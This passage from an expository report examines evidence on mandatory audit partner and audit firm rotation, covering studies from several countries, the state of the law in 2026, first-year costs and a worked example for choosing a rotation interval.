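The median audit took 6,530 hours, so the first-year increase comes to about 150 hours. The audit firm does this extra work for a slightly lower fee. Clients seem to use the change of partner as a chance to bargain, since the discount appears mainly in cities where audit firms compete hard for business. Fees then rise over the rest of the term.

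In the fifth year, the lead partner's hours fall by about 15 percent while total partner hours rise. Gipper and colleagues interpret this as shadowing, in which the next lead partner starts learning about the client before taking over. The difference between larger and smaller companies supports this interpretation. At larger companies, total partner hours rise by almost 4 percent in the outgoing partner's last year, and the new lead partner then needs hardly any extra time in the first year. At smaller companies, there is no reliable rise before the handover, and the new partner works nearly 6 percent more hours in the first year.

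Shadowing probably doesn't explain the whole fall in the lead partner's hours. The fall is about 17 percent on the study's logarithmic scale at both larger and smaller companies, although the smaller ones show no sign of shadowing. Some of it could come from efficiency, and some from the loss of interest that Winn's participants showed. The PCAOB also changed how it collected partner hours. The figures for all partners cover 2008 to 2011 and those for lead partners cover 2012 to 2014, so no one can compare changes in the two within the same audit.

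Audit firms spend time and money to make the handover to a new partner smooth. In *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation?* (CPA Practice Advisor, 2020), Gipper says this preparation probably explains why a fresh look brings so little measurable gain. It may prevent mistakes by a partner who doesn't know the client, but it may also make the new partner's view less fresh.

### New teams and early departures

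A new lead partner often works with the same reviewing partner and senior managers as the old one. Gipper and colleagues therefore looked separately at teams where a new reviewing partner or senior manager arrived with the new lead partner. In these teams' first year, a restatement announcement was about 1.7 percentage points more likely than when the lead partner changed alone. Once the model accounts for new teams, the general link between partner tenure and announcements is no longer reliable. Most of the fresh-look effect therefore seems to come from changing more than one person at once.

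New teams also appear to miss more. The accounts they approved in their first year were about 2.3 percentage points more likely to need restating later. These figures fit a trade-off between fresh attention and lost knowledge, though audit firms may also have sent new teams to clients already in trouble. Changing the audit firm, which happened only 431 times, was more disruptive. Audit hours were about 10 percent higher in the first year, and the chance of a PCAOB finding was about 11 percentage points higher. The incoming firm was also more likely to flag weak controls.

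The findings differ for partners who leave early. Gipper and colleagues separated departures with a visible reason, such as retirement, promotion or a move to another office, from the rest. Restatements, warnings about weak controls and PCAOB findings were all more common in the year before an unexplained departure, but none was more common before a departure with a visible reason. In a follow-up, *Determinants and Career Consequences of Early Audit Partner Rotations*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz found that partners who left early went on to lead fewer and less risky audits of listed companies and received lower ratings. Their replacements were more senior and had good records.

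Audit firms therefore seem to replace partners after a bad audit without waiting for the five-year limit, perhaps sometimes under pressure from clients. If weaker partners leave early, those who reach years four and five are better than average, and their good work could hide a decline among partners who stay. The main results hardly changed when the researchers marked the years around early departures separately, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

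### Why studies of rotation disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because a simple count of restatements after a change of partner mixes old errors that the new partner found with new errors that the new partner approved. Suppose a company overstates its profit in 2010, and a new partner takes over in 2012 and finds the error that year. The faulty accounts belong to the old partner's record, and the restatement announced in 2012 is a success for the new partner. If the new partner also approves an error in the 2012 accounts, that is a failure, but it will enter the data only when somebody discovers it.

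Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017), in *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations*, measured how often misstatements occurred separately from how often they were discovered. They identified partners from letters between companies and the SEC, and compared companies whose partner changed with others whose partner stayed. After a change, restatement discoveries and announcements rose, but the frequency of misstatements did not change. Companies also set aside larger allowances against tax benefits they might never use, which suggests more cautious accounting. These results agree with those of Gipper and colleagues more than the studies' different conclusions suggest. Both studies found that more old errors came to light under new partners, and neither found that new partners let fewer errors through.

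Kuang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States*, reached a less favorable result. They searched 1.3 million company filings from 2003 to 2019 for statements that a partner had left because of the five-year rule, and found 171 cases. They compared the accounts from the one or two years before each change with those from the one or two years after. They found no improvement, and some sign that material misstatements became more likely, particularly where the audit firm itself was fairly new to the client.

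That detail fits an explanation based on lost knowledge, because a firm that has audited a company for many years has colleagues and files to help a new partner. But misstatements are rare, and a few cases among the 171 handovers can change the result, so the researchers urge caution. The companies studied were also unusual, since most companies never mentioned a change of partner in their filings, and those that did were larger than average and had kept their audit firms for longer.

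Other American studies relied on a guess about when partners left. Litt, Sharma and colleagues, in *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality*, started from companies that had changed audit firms and assumed the first partner stayed exactly five years. They found lower reporting quality in the two years after the assumed handover than in the two years before. *Costs of mandatory periodic audit partner rotation* reports higher fees and later audit reports after rotation, whereas Gipper and colleagues found that fees fell. The PCAOB records show that 38 percent of partner changes came early, so the assumed dates must often be wrong, and the records are better evidence on fees, at least for clients of the large firms.

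The Chinese result is harder to reconcile with the American ones, but it is based on a different measure, audit adjustments. These correct errors before the accounts are published, so no restatement follows and outsiders never learn of them. New American partners could be making more adjustments without clearly changing most of the measures Gipper and colleagues used. American partners also face strict oversight and a greater risk of lawsuits throughout their term, so they may leave fewer errors for a successor to find.

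The choice of companies explains less than one might expect. Most American studies concentrate on large companies with large auditors, where shadowing is affordable. Biswas and colleagues covered nearly the whole Australian market outside finance, including small audit firms, with 25,756 client-years from 2004 to 2023. Accrual quality did not change after 1,573 rotations at the five-year limit, or over the new partners' later years. But after early rotations, it was better in the new partner's second to fifth years than in the old partner's last year. This fits the idea that some early departures are a response to trouble. Australia has no suitable data on restatements, so the study can't show whether new partners there uncover more old errors.

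### Whether five years is short enough

Supporters of the rule can reasonably reply that these results may show it working. If partners' work gets worse only after six or seven years, a five-year limit removes them before that happens, and researchers who study partners under that limit will find no decline. Gipper and colleagues consider this plausible, though they add that a longer term might give similar results at lower cost.

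The reply is right that their findings can't show the rule to be useless. Every company in the sample was subject to it, so there were no partners in their eighth year for comparison. Partners who know from the start that they will have to hand over may also behave differently throughout. But the findings do count against one version of the worry, that attention fades steadily from the first year. Some of that loss should have appeared by the fifth year, and any effect on the accruals was too small to detect.

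Testing the reply requires looking at partners who stayed longer. Carey and Simnett (2006) studied Australia before 2004, when the law set no limit. They found that partners with more than seven years' service were less likely to warn that a client might not survive, and that their clients were more likely to meet or beat earnings targets, which can be a sign of managed profits. Biswas and colleagues point out that the decline was limited to auditors outside the six largest firms. In Taiwan, however, Chen, Lin and Lin (2008) found that accruals improved as partners stayed longer.

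American not-for-profit organisations offer a closer comparison, because no law requires their audit partners to rotate. Many audit firms set their own seven-year limit for these clients, but some set none. According to Gipper and colleagues, Fitzgerald, Omer and Thompson (2018) examined auditors' opinions on these organisations' financial controls and found signs that long-serving partners had grown too close to their clients. These organisations have no shareholders or stock analysts watching their accounts, so a partner's standards may slip further than at a listed company.

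The evidence makes a decline after about seven years believable, mainly where few other people are checking. It doesn't show that listed companies with large auditors would suffer if the limit were seven years instead of five.

These studies are also poorly suited to finding gradual drift. Suppose a company raises a valuation by an unjustified 4 percent a year, and each new partner compares it only with last year's figure. The error grows as fast in a partner's first year as in the fifth, so comparing audits by partner tenure would not reveal it. After three partners and fifteen years, the valuation is 80 percent above where it began, although the company has followed the rotation rule.

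### Rotation in name only

A company can also follow the rule without getting a fresh look. Suppose the outgoing partner chooses a successor who has worked under them for years and was promoted with their help. The new partner has no formal responsibility for the old accounts, but reopening them would embarrass a mentor, so most of the old loyalty remains.

Shadowing can have a similar effect without any bad intent. According to Biswas and colleagues, Dodgson and colleagues (2020) interviewed 20 American partners and learned that five of the largest firms introduce the successor up to two years before the handover, as a "relationship partner" who makes no audit decisions. By the time the successor takes charge, they may have heard the client's explanation for every doubtful estimate and watched a colleague accept it. They may already regard those estimates as normal, even though they didn't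 approve them.

The former partner may also stay involved with the client after rotating off. When the SEC was writing its rules in 2003, one commentator warned that a short cooling-off period would let partners fill the gap between two terms by serving the same client as its relationship partner. They could still advise the new lead partner and reassure the client's managers. The five-year absence makes this harder to sustain, and IESBA sought tighter limits on what former partners may do during that absence for the same reason.

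Someone judging an existing arrangement can check the audit firm's records for signs that the former partner still has influence. They should ask who proposed the successor, how long the two partners had worked together, and when the successor first attended client meetings. Time sheets and calendars will show whether the former partner still works on the client's affairs. An occasional factual question is harmless, but regular meetings with the finance director or comments on draft accounts mean that the influence continues.

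The first-year file is more revealing. It should show that the new partner went back to the evidence for some of the client's largest estimates. If it only repeats last year's reasoning with new figures, the change of partner has added little. It also helps to check whether the new partner wrote down any doubts before reading the predecessor's conclusions, because doubts recorded afterwards are more likely to follow the predecessor's.

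Extra hours alone are a poor test of whether a new partner has taken a fresh look at the accounts. A partner at a large company may have studied the business in advance, and one at a small company may spend the extra time just finding out how the business works. A first year without corrections doesn't prove much either, since the old accounts may have been sound. But if an audit firm has changed partners at 30 clients and none of the new partners has revised an inherited judgement, it should have someone outside the old teams re-examine a few of the largest judgements.

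## Replacing the audit firm

A new partner from the same firm works with colleagues who signed the old accounts and may not want to reopen them. Audit firm rotation removes that obstacle because the new auditors work for a competitor that approved none of the earlier accounts. But the client's whole audit team leaves at once, taking most of its knowledge of the business. Governments have argued for fifty years about whether the benefit outweighs this loss, and several have changed their position.

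### Where the law stands in 2026

Italy has the longest experience with mandatory audit firm rotation. A 1975 presidential decree limited audit firms to nine years with the same client. In 2006 Italy added a six-year limit for the partner in charge, and raised it to seven in 2013. In *Empirical evidence on audit quality under a dual mandatory auditor rotation rule*, Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio trace the partner limit to the scandals at Enron and the Italian dairy group Parmalat.

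The European Union adopted audit firm rotation after the financial crisis of 2008. The European Commission proposed that companies change audit firms every six to nine years, but by late 2012 the European Parliament was debating limits of 25 and 21 years, according to *What do we know about mandatory audit firm rotation?* (Ewelt-Knauer, Gold and Pott, 2012). The final law, *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014), has applied to listed companies, banks and insurers since June 2016. It sets a maximum of ten years, and member states may choose a shorter one (Accountancy Europe, 2022).

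Many companies can keep their auditor for much longer. According to Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, a company that puts its audit out to public tender may keep the same firm for up to 20 years, and one that appoints a second firm to share the audit may keep it for 24. A clause reproduced by the legal service Better Regulation then bars the departing firm and the other EU members of its network from auditing the company for four years. Britain also has limits of ten and 20 years.

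The United States has considered firm rotation twice since the Enron scandal and has not adopted it. In 2003 the GAO concluded that rotation might not be the most efficient way to improve audits, given the cost and the lost knowledge, and recommended waiting to see how the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms worked. The PCAOB raised the idea again in 2011 and received 684 letters. About 94 percent opposed it, according to *Mandatory audit firm rotation* (2025), a University of Pretoria master's thesis that reviews the research. The PCAOB dropped the idea in early 2014 without ever making a formal proposal.

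In 2013 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to forbid the PCAOB to require rotation, as Florio (2024) records in *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*. The Senate did not pass it, and it never became law. Some accounts, including the Australian Treasury's *Regulation of accounting, auditing and consulting firms in Australia* (2026), nevertheless say that American law now forbids the PCAOB to require rotation.

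Other countries adopted firm rotation and then abandoned it, or lost it in court.

| Country | Rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Two years, for banks | Ended in 1991 |
| Spain | Nine years, from 1988 | Ended in 1995, before any company had to change |
| Austria | Six years, enacted in 2001 | Ended in 2004 |
| Singapore | Five years for local banks, from 2002 | Suspended in 2008, ended in 2017 |
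| South Korea | Seven years, in force from 2006 | Ended by 2010 |
| South Africa | Ten years, due to start in 2023 | Set aside by a court in May 2023 |

These reversals are weak evidence on whether rotation harms audits. Lennox, in *Auditor tenure and rotation*, finds the official reasons unpersuasive. Spanish officials said that the rule had already increased competition and that new audit teams were expensive to train, but did not mention audit quality. Singapore suspended its rule to spare banks the expense during the financial crisis, although a crisis is when most audit failures come to light. According to Deloitte (2026), Singapore later ended the rule, citing the loss of knowledge and the lack of conclusive research in favour of rotation. In South Africa, the court ruled only on whether the audit regulator had the power to make the rule.

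Since 2020, South Korea has required a listed company that has chosen its own auditor for six years to accept one chosen by the regulator for the next three. This changes the audit firm and temporarily takes away the managers' power to choose it.

Australia requires audit partners to rotate but not audit firms. In July 2026, the Treasury published options for changing this. Companies would have to disclose how long their audit firm and lead partner had served, invite tenders every ten years and change firms after 20. The Treasury also suggests a softer 20-year limit, under which a company could keep its auditor if it explained why in its annual report. The government had not approved any of these options when the Treasury published them, and the consultation closed on 12 August.

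### The case for and against

Supporters argue that rotation leaves the auditor with less to lose by confronting a client. Lennox gives the example of an audit firm that earns $10 a year from a client and expects to keep it for ten more years. A quarrel with the managers puts $100 of future profit at risk, but only $50 if the law will end the relationship in five years anyway. Under a nine-year limit, however, a newly appointed firm still has up to $90 to lose, so rotation helps independence least just after a change, when the auditor also knows the least about the client.

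Supporters of firm rotation also argue that changing the partner isn't enough. In 2010 the European Commission said that keeping one audit firm for decades seemed incompatible with proper standards of independence, and that familiarity remained a threat even when partners rotated. Managers and junior staff do much of the audit and can also become too trusting, but partner rotation may leave them in place.

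In its *Submission to Treasury* (2026), the Australian Shareholders' Association supports a 20-year limit on an auditor's tenure, because long relationships can make an auditor too familiar with a client and weaken investors' confidence. It accepts that long service can also give an auditor valuable knowledge and isn't automatically a sign of poor work. But it opposes letting a company keep its auditor indefinitely by repeatedly explaining the decision, which the Treasury's softer version of the limit might allow.

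Audit firms and companies mostly oppose the rule. Deloitte told the Treasury that an auditor needs a deep understanding of a complex company to challenge its managers, and that this takes years to build. It expects rotation to raise costs, disrupt companies and their auditors, and leave companies with fewer suitable auditors. The Treasury reports that company directors also expect costs to rise while new auditors get to know the business. In its *Submission on the regulation of accounting, auditing and consulting firms in Australia* (2026), the directors' professional body, AICD, warns more generally against reforms that treat all companies alike.

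Smaller audit firms have more to gain from rotation. PKF Australia told the Treasury that rotation lets firms grow enough to take on large international clients.

Deloitte points out that audit fees in Britain have risen by 75 percent since the country introduced rotation along with other reforms. The other reforms and ordinary inflation also raised fees, so the figure doesn't measure the cost of rotation alone. Deloitte also notes that audit firms had served Australia's 200 largest companies for an average of 13.2 years in 2022, well below the proposed limit of 20. But the relationships ranged from one year to 58, and a limit is meant for the long ones.

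The average also counts only the years served so far. If companies changed auditors at a steady rate, their relationships would be about halfway through, on average, on any given date. Relationships that averaged 13 years in 2022 would then last about 26 years in total.

### Why voluntary changes mislead

Some studies find that rotating audit firms improves audits, although Deloitte says it knows of no such evidence. Other studies find harm or no effect. Florio reviewed 128 studies of firm and partner rotation published from 2000 to 2022. Until 2015, favourable and unfavourable results were roughly balanced. Since then, favourable results have been slightly more common, at least in Europe, Australasia and the Middle East. The results depend on the research question, the type of rotation, the method and the local rules.

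A count like this can't settle the matter, because it gives a weak study as much weight as a strong one. In the Middle East and Africa, for example, most of the research uses questionnaires, which show whether people believe rotation works but not whether it improves audits.

Much of the older research compares companies that chose to change auditors with companies that did not. Figures from the PCAOB's *Data Points* (2025) show why this can mislead. From 2005 to 2024, 29 percent of American companies that announced a restatement and had to warn investors not to rely on their earlier accounts had changed audit firms in the previous year, compared with about 11 percent of companies generally in a given year.

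About 3 percent of companies announce such a restatement each year, or 30 out of 1,000. About nine of those 30 restatements follow a change of auditor. About 110 of the 1,000 companies will have changed auditors, so about 8 percent of the companies that changed go on to restate, compared with 2.4 percent of the others. This calculation is rough because it treats the year before a restatement as a calendar year, but the gap is large.

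These restatements don't show that changing auditors causes errors. As with changes of partner, some will correct old errors that the new firm found. Companies in trouble are also more likely to change auditors. Their managers may dismiss a firm that asks awkward questions and look for a more agreeable one, or the firm may resign because it no longer trusts the managers. A law that made every company change on a fixed date would mostly affect companies without such trouble, so the 29 percent figure can't predict what would happen to them.

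The same problem weakens some of the evidence opponents rely on most. Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent reporting was more likely during an audit firm's first three years with a client than later, and found no increase after nine years. Opponents take this as proof that new auditors miss things, but companies that mislead investors change auditors more often, so they are more likely to have a new one at any given time. Auditors tend to leave bad clients, which may partly explain why long relationships look good.

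### What happened when the law forced a change

A legal deadline for changing audit firms largely removes this problem, because it applies to both sound and troubled companies. Lennox reviews four studies of such rules. Ruiz-Barbadillo and colleagues (2009) studied Spain, Kwon and colleagues (2011) studied South Korea, Cameran and colleagues (2012) studied Italy, and Harris and Whisenant (2012) combined evidence from Brazil, South Korea and Italy.

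| Where | Hours and fees in the new firm's first year | Quality of accounts or audits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Not studied | No change in warnings about failing companies when the rule ended | No company ever had to change |
| South Korea | More hours, higher fees | Larger profit-raising accruals in the first year, but no change on two other measures | Hours and fees may have risen in those years anyway |
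| Italy | More hours, no increase in fees | Some sign of lower quality in the first three years | Relies on accruals |
| Brazil, South Korea and Italy | Not studied | Better after Brazil and South Korea adopted the rule, but worse in the years just before and after a change | Relies on measures of the accounts, not the audit |

Judging by the Italian figures, the incoming audit firm appears to absorb much of the first-year cost by working longer without charging more. Ewelt-Knauer and colleagues also found that Italian companies often used a change of auditor to negotiate a lower price per hour. The lower price saves the client money but could tempt the new firm to cut corners in the year when it has the most to learn.

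Italian audit firms charged higher fees and put in more effort before a forced change, according to Horton and colleagues' account of a later study by Cameran and colleagues (2015). This goes against opponents' fear that a firm will lose interest in its last year, much as Harvey Pitt suggested about partners. Like the departing partners in China, outgoing firms may worry about what a successor will find. But Horton and colleagues found no improvement in the accounts themselves in the last year, so the extra work may not have achieved much.

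A rotation rule can improve audits in general even though each change of firm makes them worse for a time, which could explain the seemingly contradictory results from the three countries. Throughout its term, a firm that knows it will eventually be replaced may be less inclined to please the client, while knowledge is lost mostly around the handover. A study of only the first year after a change would record the harm from rotation and miss much of the benefit.

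Accruals can also make a useful change of auditor look harmful. Suppose a company has gradually overvalued its inventory by $20 million, and a new audit firm insists on correcting it all at once. This produces an unusually large accrual in the new firm's first year. A measure based only on the size of accruals, and not on whether they raise or lower profit, will show a fall in quality even though the new firm has just corrected years of drift. This doesn't explain the South Korean result, because accruals there raised profits. But a study should report the direction of accruals before anyone blames the new auditor.

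The experience of Italy and South Korea may not apply elsewhere. Italian audit firms received three-year contracts, up to the nine-year limit, and South Korean companies also had to keep an auditor for at least three years. This made managers less able to threaten a new firm with early dismissal. Rotation may do less for auditor independence in a country without this protection.

### Italy's double rule

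Most studies look at either firm rotation or partner rotation, so they can't show what one adds to the other. Horton and colleagues studied both in Italy from 2006 to 2012. Because the limits for firms and partners differed, some companies changed partner within the same audit firm while others changed both. The researchers estimated the effect of each type of change while controlling for the other.

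They measured quality mainly from the accounts, using signs of manipulation such as abnormal accruals (those that a company's ordinary business does not explain). These signs were 26 to 36 percent lower when the partner changed. Changing the audit firm brought no further improvement. The finding about partners held when the researchers compared only the year of a change with the year before it. They also found that before 2006, when only the firm had to rotate, changing firms was largely unrelated to the quality of the accounts.

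Investors seemed to share this view. If they trust reported profits, share prices should follow those profits more closely. Compared with years when nothing changed, the link between prices and profits was stronger after a change of partner and weaker after a change of firm. But this difference disappeared when the researchers looked only at the year of the change and the year before.

The simplest explanation is that a new partner brings fresh attention, but changing the whole firm loses enough knowledge of the client to cancel the benefit. If so, a country that already rotates partners has little reason to rotate firms.

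Horton and colleagues offer another explanation that leads to the opposite conclusion. A new partner may be willing to correct the firm's old errors only because a competitor will soon take over and might expose them. Firm rotation would then make partner rotation work, even though nothing improves in the year the firm changes.

The American results give the second explanation some support. Gipper and colleagues found no clear improvement in audit quality from partner rotation in the United States, where a company can keep the same audit firm indefinitely. But stricter American oversight could also explain the difference. Choosing between the explanations would require evidence from a period when Italy rotated only partners, and Italy has never had such a period.

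### Europe since 2016

The EU rule should eventually provide much better evidence because it covers many countries with different legal systems, but it has not yet settled the question. Florio, whose review covers work up to 2022, calls for more cross-country research on the EU. *Mandatory audit firm rotation*, which also reviews later work, still finds no agreement on whether the rule improves audit quality or independence.

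Part of the difficulty is that many companies haven't had to change auditors. Companies that hold a tender can keep the same auditor for 20 years, and transitional rules gave those with the longest-serving auditors until 2020 to replace them. Other companies chose to change early. A study that counts these early changes as forced has the same problem as a study of voluntary changes, since companies that are unhappy with their auditors may be the first to change.

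Deloitte says audit quality in Britain has improved since a large company collapsed in 2018, and credits the wider reforms that followed, including closer supervision of audit firms. Rotation may have contributed, but a nationwide improvement can't show how much.

### Laboratory experiments

In experiments, the researcher randomly assigns who works under which rule, so the results aren't skewed by who chooses to change auditors. Ewelt-Knauer and colleagues found that the results of these studies largely support rotation, with auditors behaving more independently when it is required.

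In the best-known experiment, Dopuch, King and Schwartz (2001) had participants play managers and auditors for money. Some auditors had to leave after a set time, some had a guaranteed minimum term, some were under both rules and some were under neither. Auditors who had to rotate were less willing to issue reports biased in the manager's favour than those under neither rule. This supports the argument about money, since an auditor who must leave gains less by pleasing the manager.

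The benefit of rotation may depend on how suspicious auditors are of the client. Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey (2015) varied whether auditors rotated and whether they had to judge how honest or how dishonest a manager was. Rotation improved audits when auditors were judging honesty but made them worse when auditors were judging dishonesty, possibly because a suspicious auditor who stays with the same manager can learn whether the suspicion is justified, while one who rotates has to start again. A firm that trains its staff to be suspicious may therefore gain less from rotation than one whose staff tend to trust their clients.

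These experiments are good evidence that rotation can change an auditor's incentives, but they can't show whether the gain is worth the knowledge lost. In a laboratory, a manager's accounts may consist of a few numbers, so a new auditor can understand them almost as well as one who has seen them before, which isn't possible at a bank with thousands of loans. This difference helps explain why experiments tend to favour rotation while studies of company records more often find harm in a new auditor's first years.

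### Fewer firms to choose from

A rule that forces companies to change auditors may do little to help smaller audit firms. A large international company often needs an auditor with specialists in many countries, and few firms have them. In Australia, the four largest audit firms, known as the Big Four, audited about 96 percent of the 200 largest companies in 2022. If these companies have to change auditors, most will probably move from one of the four to another.

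This has happened in Britain. AB magazine's *Fingers in pies* reports that 29 companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large companies on the London stock market, changed auditors in 2024, and that all of them chose another Big Four firm. According to the FRC, Britain's audit regulator, the Big Four earned 98 percent of the audit fees that FTSE 350 companies paid that year.

Smaller firms carried out 13 percent of FTSE 350 audits in 2024, up from 6 percent in 2020. Their share of audits across all listed companies, banks and insurers rose from 22 to 40 percent. The growth looks much smaller when measured by fees, because the largest companies pay by far the most. None of it came from the 29 changes of auditor in 2024, and the figures don't show how much was due to rotation in general.

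Studies elsewhere are less encouraging. Ewelt-Knauer and colleagues conclude that rotation in Italy and South Korea may have reduced competition. *Mandatory audit firm rotation* finds that rotation tends to increase market concentration, although researchers have studied this less than audit quality. Deloitte notes that Grant Thornton, a firm in the tier below the Big Four, stopped competing for FTSE 350 audits in 2018 because of the cost of bidding.

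Consulting work narrows the choice further. An audit firm that designed a company's accounting system can't independently judge whether the system works, so it may have to turn down the audit. Suppose a bank needs a Big Four auditor and must by law replace its current one. If a second firm audits the bank's main competitor and a third designed the bank's accounting system, only one is left. That firm knows it has no competition, so the bank is in a poor position to bargain over price or quality.

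The Treasury therefore expects companies to start a tender early enough for bidders to give up conflicting work. But a firm that earns large consulting fees from a company may prefer to keep that work rather than take on the audit. Auditing brought in only about a fifth of the Big Four's Australian revenue in 2025, according to the Australian Shareholders' Association.

The prospect of consulting work can also weaken the independence that rotation is meant to protect. The EU's four-year ban stops the old firm from auditing the client, but not from selling the client advice. A firm in its final year may therefore still want to please the managers so that they will hire it as a consultant. To get the full benefit of rotation, a company should agree in advance that the outgoing firm won't take on such work for some years.

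### Parmalat and the subsidiaries that stayed behind

Parmalat's accounting fraud, one of Europe's largest, continued for several years after the company changed its audit firm as Italian law required. Grant Thornton's Italian arm had audited the group until 1999, when it reached the nine-year limit and Deloitte replaced it as the main auditor. But Grant Thornton continued to audit some subsidiaries, including Bonlat, which was registered in the Cayman Islands.

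Bonlat's books showed €3.95 billion in an account at Bank of America. In December 2003 the bank said the account did not exist, and Parmalat collapsed within days. Deloitte had signed the group's accounts, but for Bonlat it relied on the work of the firm it had replaced.

Opponents of rotation are right that the rule did not prevent the fraud. But the case is a poor test of what a new auditor would have found, because the new firm did not audit the company that supposedly held the missing money.

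The EU rule only partly closes this gap. Its four-year ban stops the old firm and members of its network within the EU from auditing the company that reached the limit. By itself, the ban would not stop a network member outside the EU from auditing one of the company's offshore subsidiaries.

Someone checking a change of audit firm should ask for a list of every company in the group, with its auditor and its share of the group's cash, assets and profit. If the new firm audits 30 of 32 subsidiaries but the other two hold most of the cash, the old firm is still checking what matters most. The new firm should take over those two first and ask their banks directly to confirm the balances.

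## Choosing the interval and handing over knowledge

Any organisation that rotates its reviewers has to decide how long each one serves and what they pass on to the next. A short interval gives old approvals less time to pile up, but it puts a beginner in charge more often. The right length depends mostly on how long a newcomer takes to learn the work and how soon familiarity starts to make reviewers less attentive.

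### What a newcomer lacks

A new auditor already knows the accounting rules and usually the industry, but not how the client operates, which computer systems produce its figures or how it tends to apply the rules. GAO estimated from a survey for *Public Accounting Firms* (2003) that 95 percent of the largest American audit firms consider such knowledge of the client of great or very great importance for spotting errors. Lennox notes that some of it carries over from similar clients, but much doesn't.

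Some of this knowledge isn't written down, such as which manager's confident answers need checking. In *Tacit Handover, Overt Mishap*, Cooper and Kamdar (2010) discuss a hospital accident that followed a poor handover, and suggest that this tacit knowledge may matter more than knowledge that is easy to write down.

A new audit firm takes years to rebuild knowledge of the company. Of the audit firms and companies that gave GAO an opinion, more than 83 percent said that a new firm needs two to three years or more before it can manage without extra resources. About 79 percent of all respondents thought a failed audit was more likely in a firm's early years with a client. If the two-to-three-year estimate is right, a firm on a five-year limit spends about half its term learning, and one on a ten-year limit about a quarter. But nearly all the respondents opposed mandatory rotation, so they had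 a reason to give high estimates.

### What the first year costs

GAO also used the survey to estimate how much more a company and its new auditor would spend in the first year after a forced change of firm.

| Extra first-year cost | Estimate | As a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Audit work | 21–39% | A normal year's audit cost |
| The audit firm's marketing | 6–11% | The first-year fee |
| The company's search for a new firm | 1–14% | The first-year fee |
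| The company's help for the new auditors | 11–39% | The first-year fee |
| Total | 43–128% | A normal year's audit cost |

If a normal audit costs $100, the first-year audit costs $121 to $139. The other three items add 18 to 64 percent of the first-year audit's cost, or $22 to $89, which gives the total in the last row. When GAO averaged all the answers instead of using the most common ones, the extra cost came to 102 percent, which makes the first year about twice as expensive as a normal one.

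A longer interval spreads this cost over more years. For a company with a $1 million audit, an extra $1.02 million comes to $204,000 a year if the company changes firms every five years and $102,000 if it changes every ten. Both amounts are small compared with the company's other expenses. GAO found that audit fees averaged 0.04 percent of operating costs at a selection of large companies. The weaker audits in the early years are therefore a more serious objection to frequent changes than the money.

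GAO's estimates of the extra cost of the work were forecasts, and the lowest was about twice the roughly 10 percent rise in first-year hours that Gipper and colleagues found when companies changed audit firms. The comparison is rough because hours aren't costs and most of those companies chose to change. Ervine (2025), in *Auditor Tenure*, relays a report that mandatory rotation has noticeably raised average fees because new firms have so much to learn, but gives no figure.

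Audit firms usually absorb the extra cost at first and recover it over the following years. About 85 percent of the large firms told GAO they did this, and 87 percent expected to charge the client instead if the law limited how long they could audit it. Lennox points out that a limit also gives a firm less time to benefit from studying the client, so if the interval is very short, auditors may never bother to learn the business properly.

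### Audit quality by length of service

In *Audit Firm Tenure, Non-Audit Services, and Internal Assessments of Audit Quality* (2015), Bell, Causholli and Knechel used one Big Four firm's internal reviews to look for the point at which long service starts to do harm. The reviews covered 265 American audits of public and private companies, according to the University of Kentucky's *Have you kept your auditor too long*. First-year audits were more likely to receive a low rating. Quality improved soon afterwards, then declined once the firm had served the client for a very long time.

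When Bell and colleagues separated private companies from those registered with the SEC, they found that private companies accounted for the late decline. Among SEC-registered companies, a high-quality audit was most likely after very long service, so the overall pattern, which suggests an ideal length of service somewhere in the middle, did not hold for them.

Partner rotation could explain the difference, because American law requires it for listed companies but not for private ones. Listed companies also have regulators and investors watching their accounts.

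The study can't establish how long a firm should stay. Its 265 audits were divided by type of client and length of service, so each group is fairly small. As in other studies of tenure, the clients a firm has kept longest may be the easiest to audit. The firm's own reviewers also judged how well its auditors had followed the audit process, and they may have shared those auditors' blind spots. The finding that first-year audits were weaker is easier to believe, because the firm had no obvious reason to mark down its own new work.

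### A worked example of the best interval

Suppose an organisation could estimate a reviewer's chance of catching a problem in each year of service. In this invented example, the chance starts at 0.50, rises as the reviewer learns the work, then falls as familiarity makes them less attentive. The third column shows the average chance over the term if the organisation changes the reviewer at the end of that year. The last two columns repeat the calculation with a better handover, which raises the chance to 0.60 in year 1 and 0.67 in year 2.

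| Year | Chance that year | Average so far | Chance with a better handover | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.60 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.560 | 0.67 | 0.635 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.600 | 0.68 | 0.650 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.620 | 0.68 | 0.658 |
| 5 | 0.65 | **0.626** | 0.65 | 0.656 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.622 | 0.60 | 0.647 |
| 7 | 0.54 | 0.610 | 0.54 | 0.631 |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.594 | 0.48 | 0.613 |

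With the ordinary handover, a five-year interval gives the highest average. The organisation should change the reviewer when next year's chance falls below the average so far. After year 4 the average is 0.620 and next year's chance is 0.65, so the reviewer should stay. After year 5 the average is 0.626 and next year's chance is 0.60, so the organisation should change the reviewer.

The rule avoids replacing the reviewer as soon as their work starts to slip. In year 5 this reviewer is past their best but still much better than a newcomer. The rule also avoids waiting until they are no better than a newcomer, which here would mean keeping them for seven years, two of them poor.

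With the better handover, the best interval falls to four years, because each change does less damage. But the averages for four and five years are almost equal, at 0.658 and 0.656. With the ordinary handover, any interval from four to seven years comes within 0.016 of the best. Improving the handover adds 0.032, twice that difference, so an organisation would probably gain more from working on the handover than from deciding between five years and six.

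The same calculation can include the drawbacks of changing reviewers. Suppose each change is as bad as 0.3 of a missed problem. Subtracting 0.3 from each term's total before dividing by its length gives 0.566 a year for a five-year interval, 0.572 for six years and 0.567 for seven, so the best interval is now six years.

A real organisation won't know these chances exactly, but it can estimate them by planting errors in the files of reviewers with different lengths of service, or by checking which year's reviewer could have found each fault discovered later. The choice of interval may also change them. In GAO's survey, about 59 percent of the large audit firms said they would probably move their most knowledgeable staff to other clients as a compulsory term neared its end. A reviewer's fifth year may therefore be worse if it is the last.

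### Problems one reviewer cannot see

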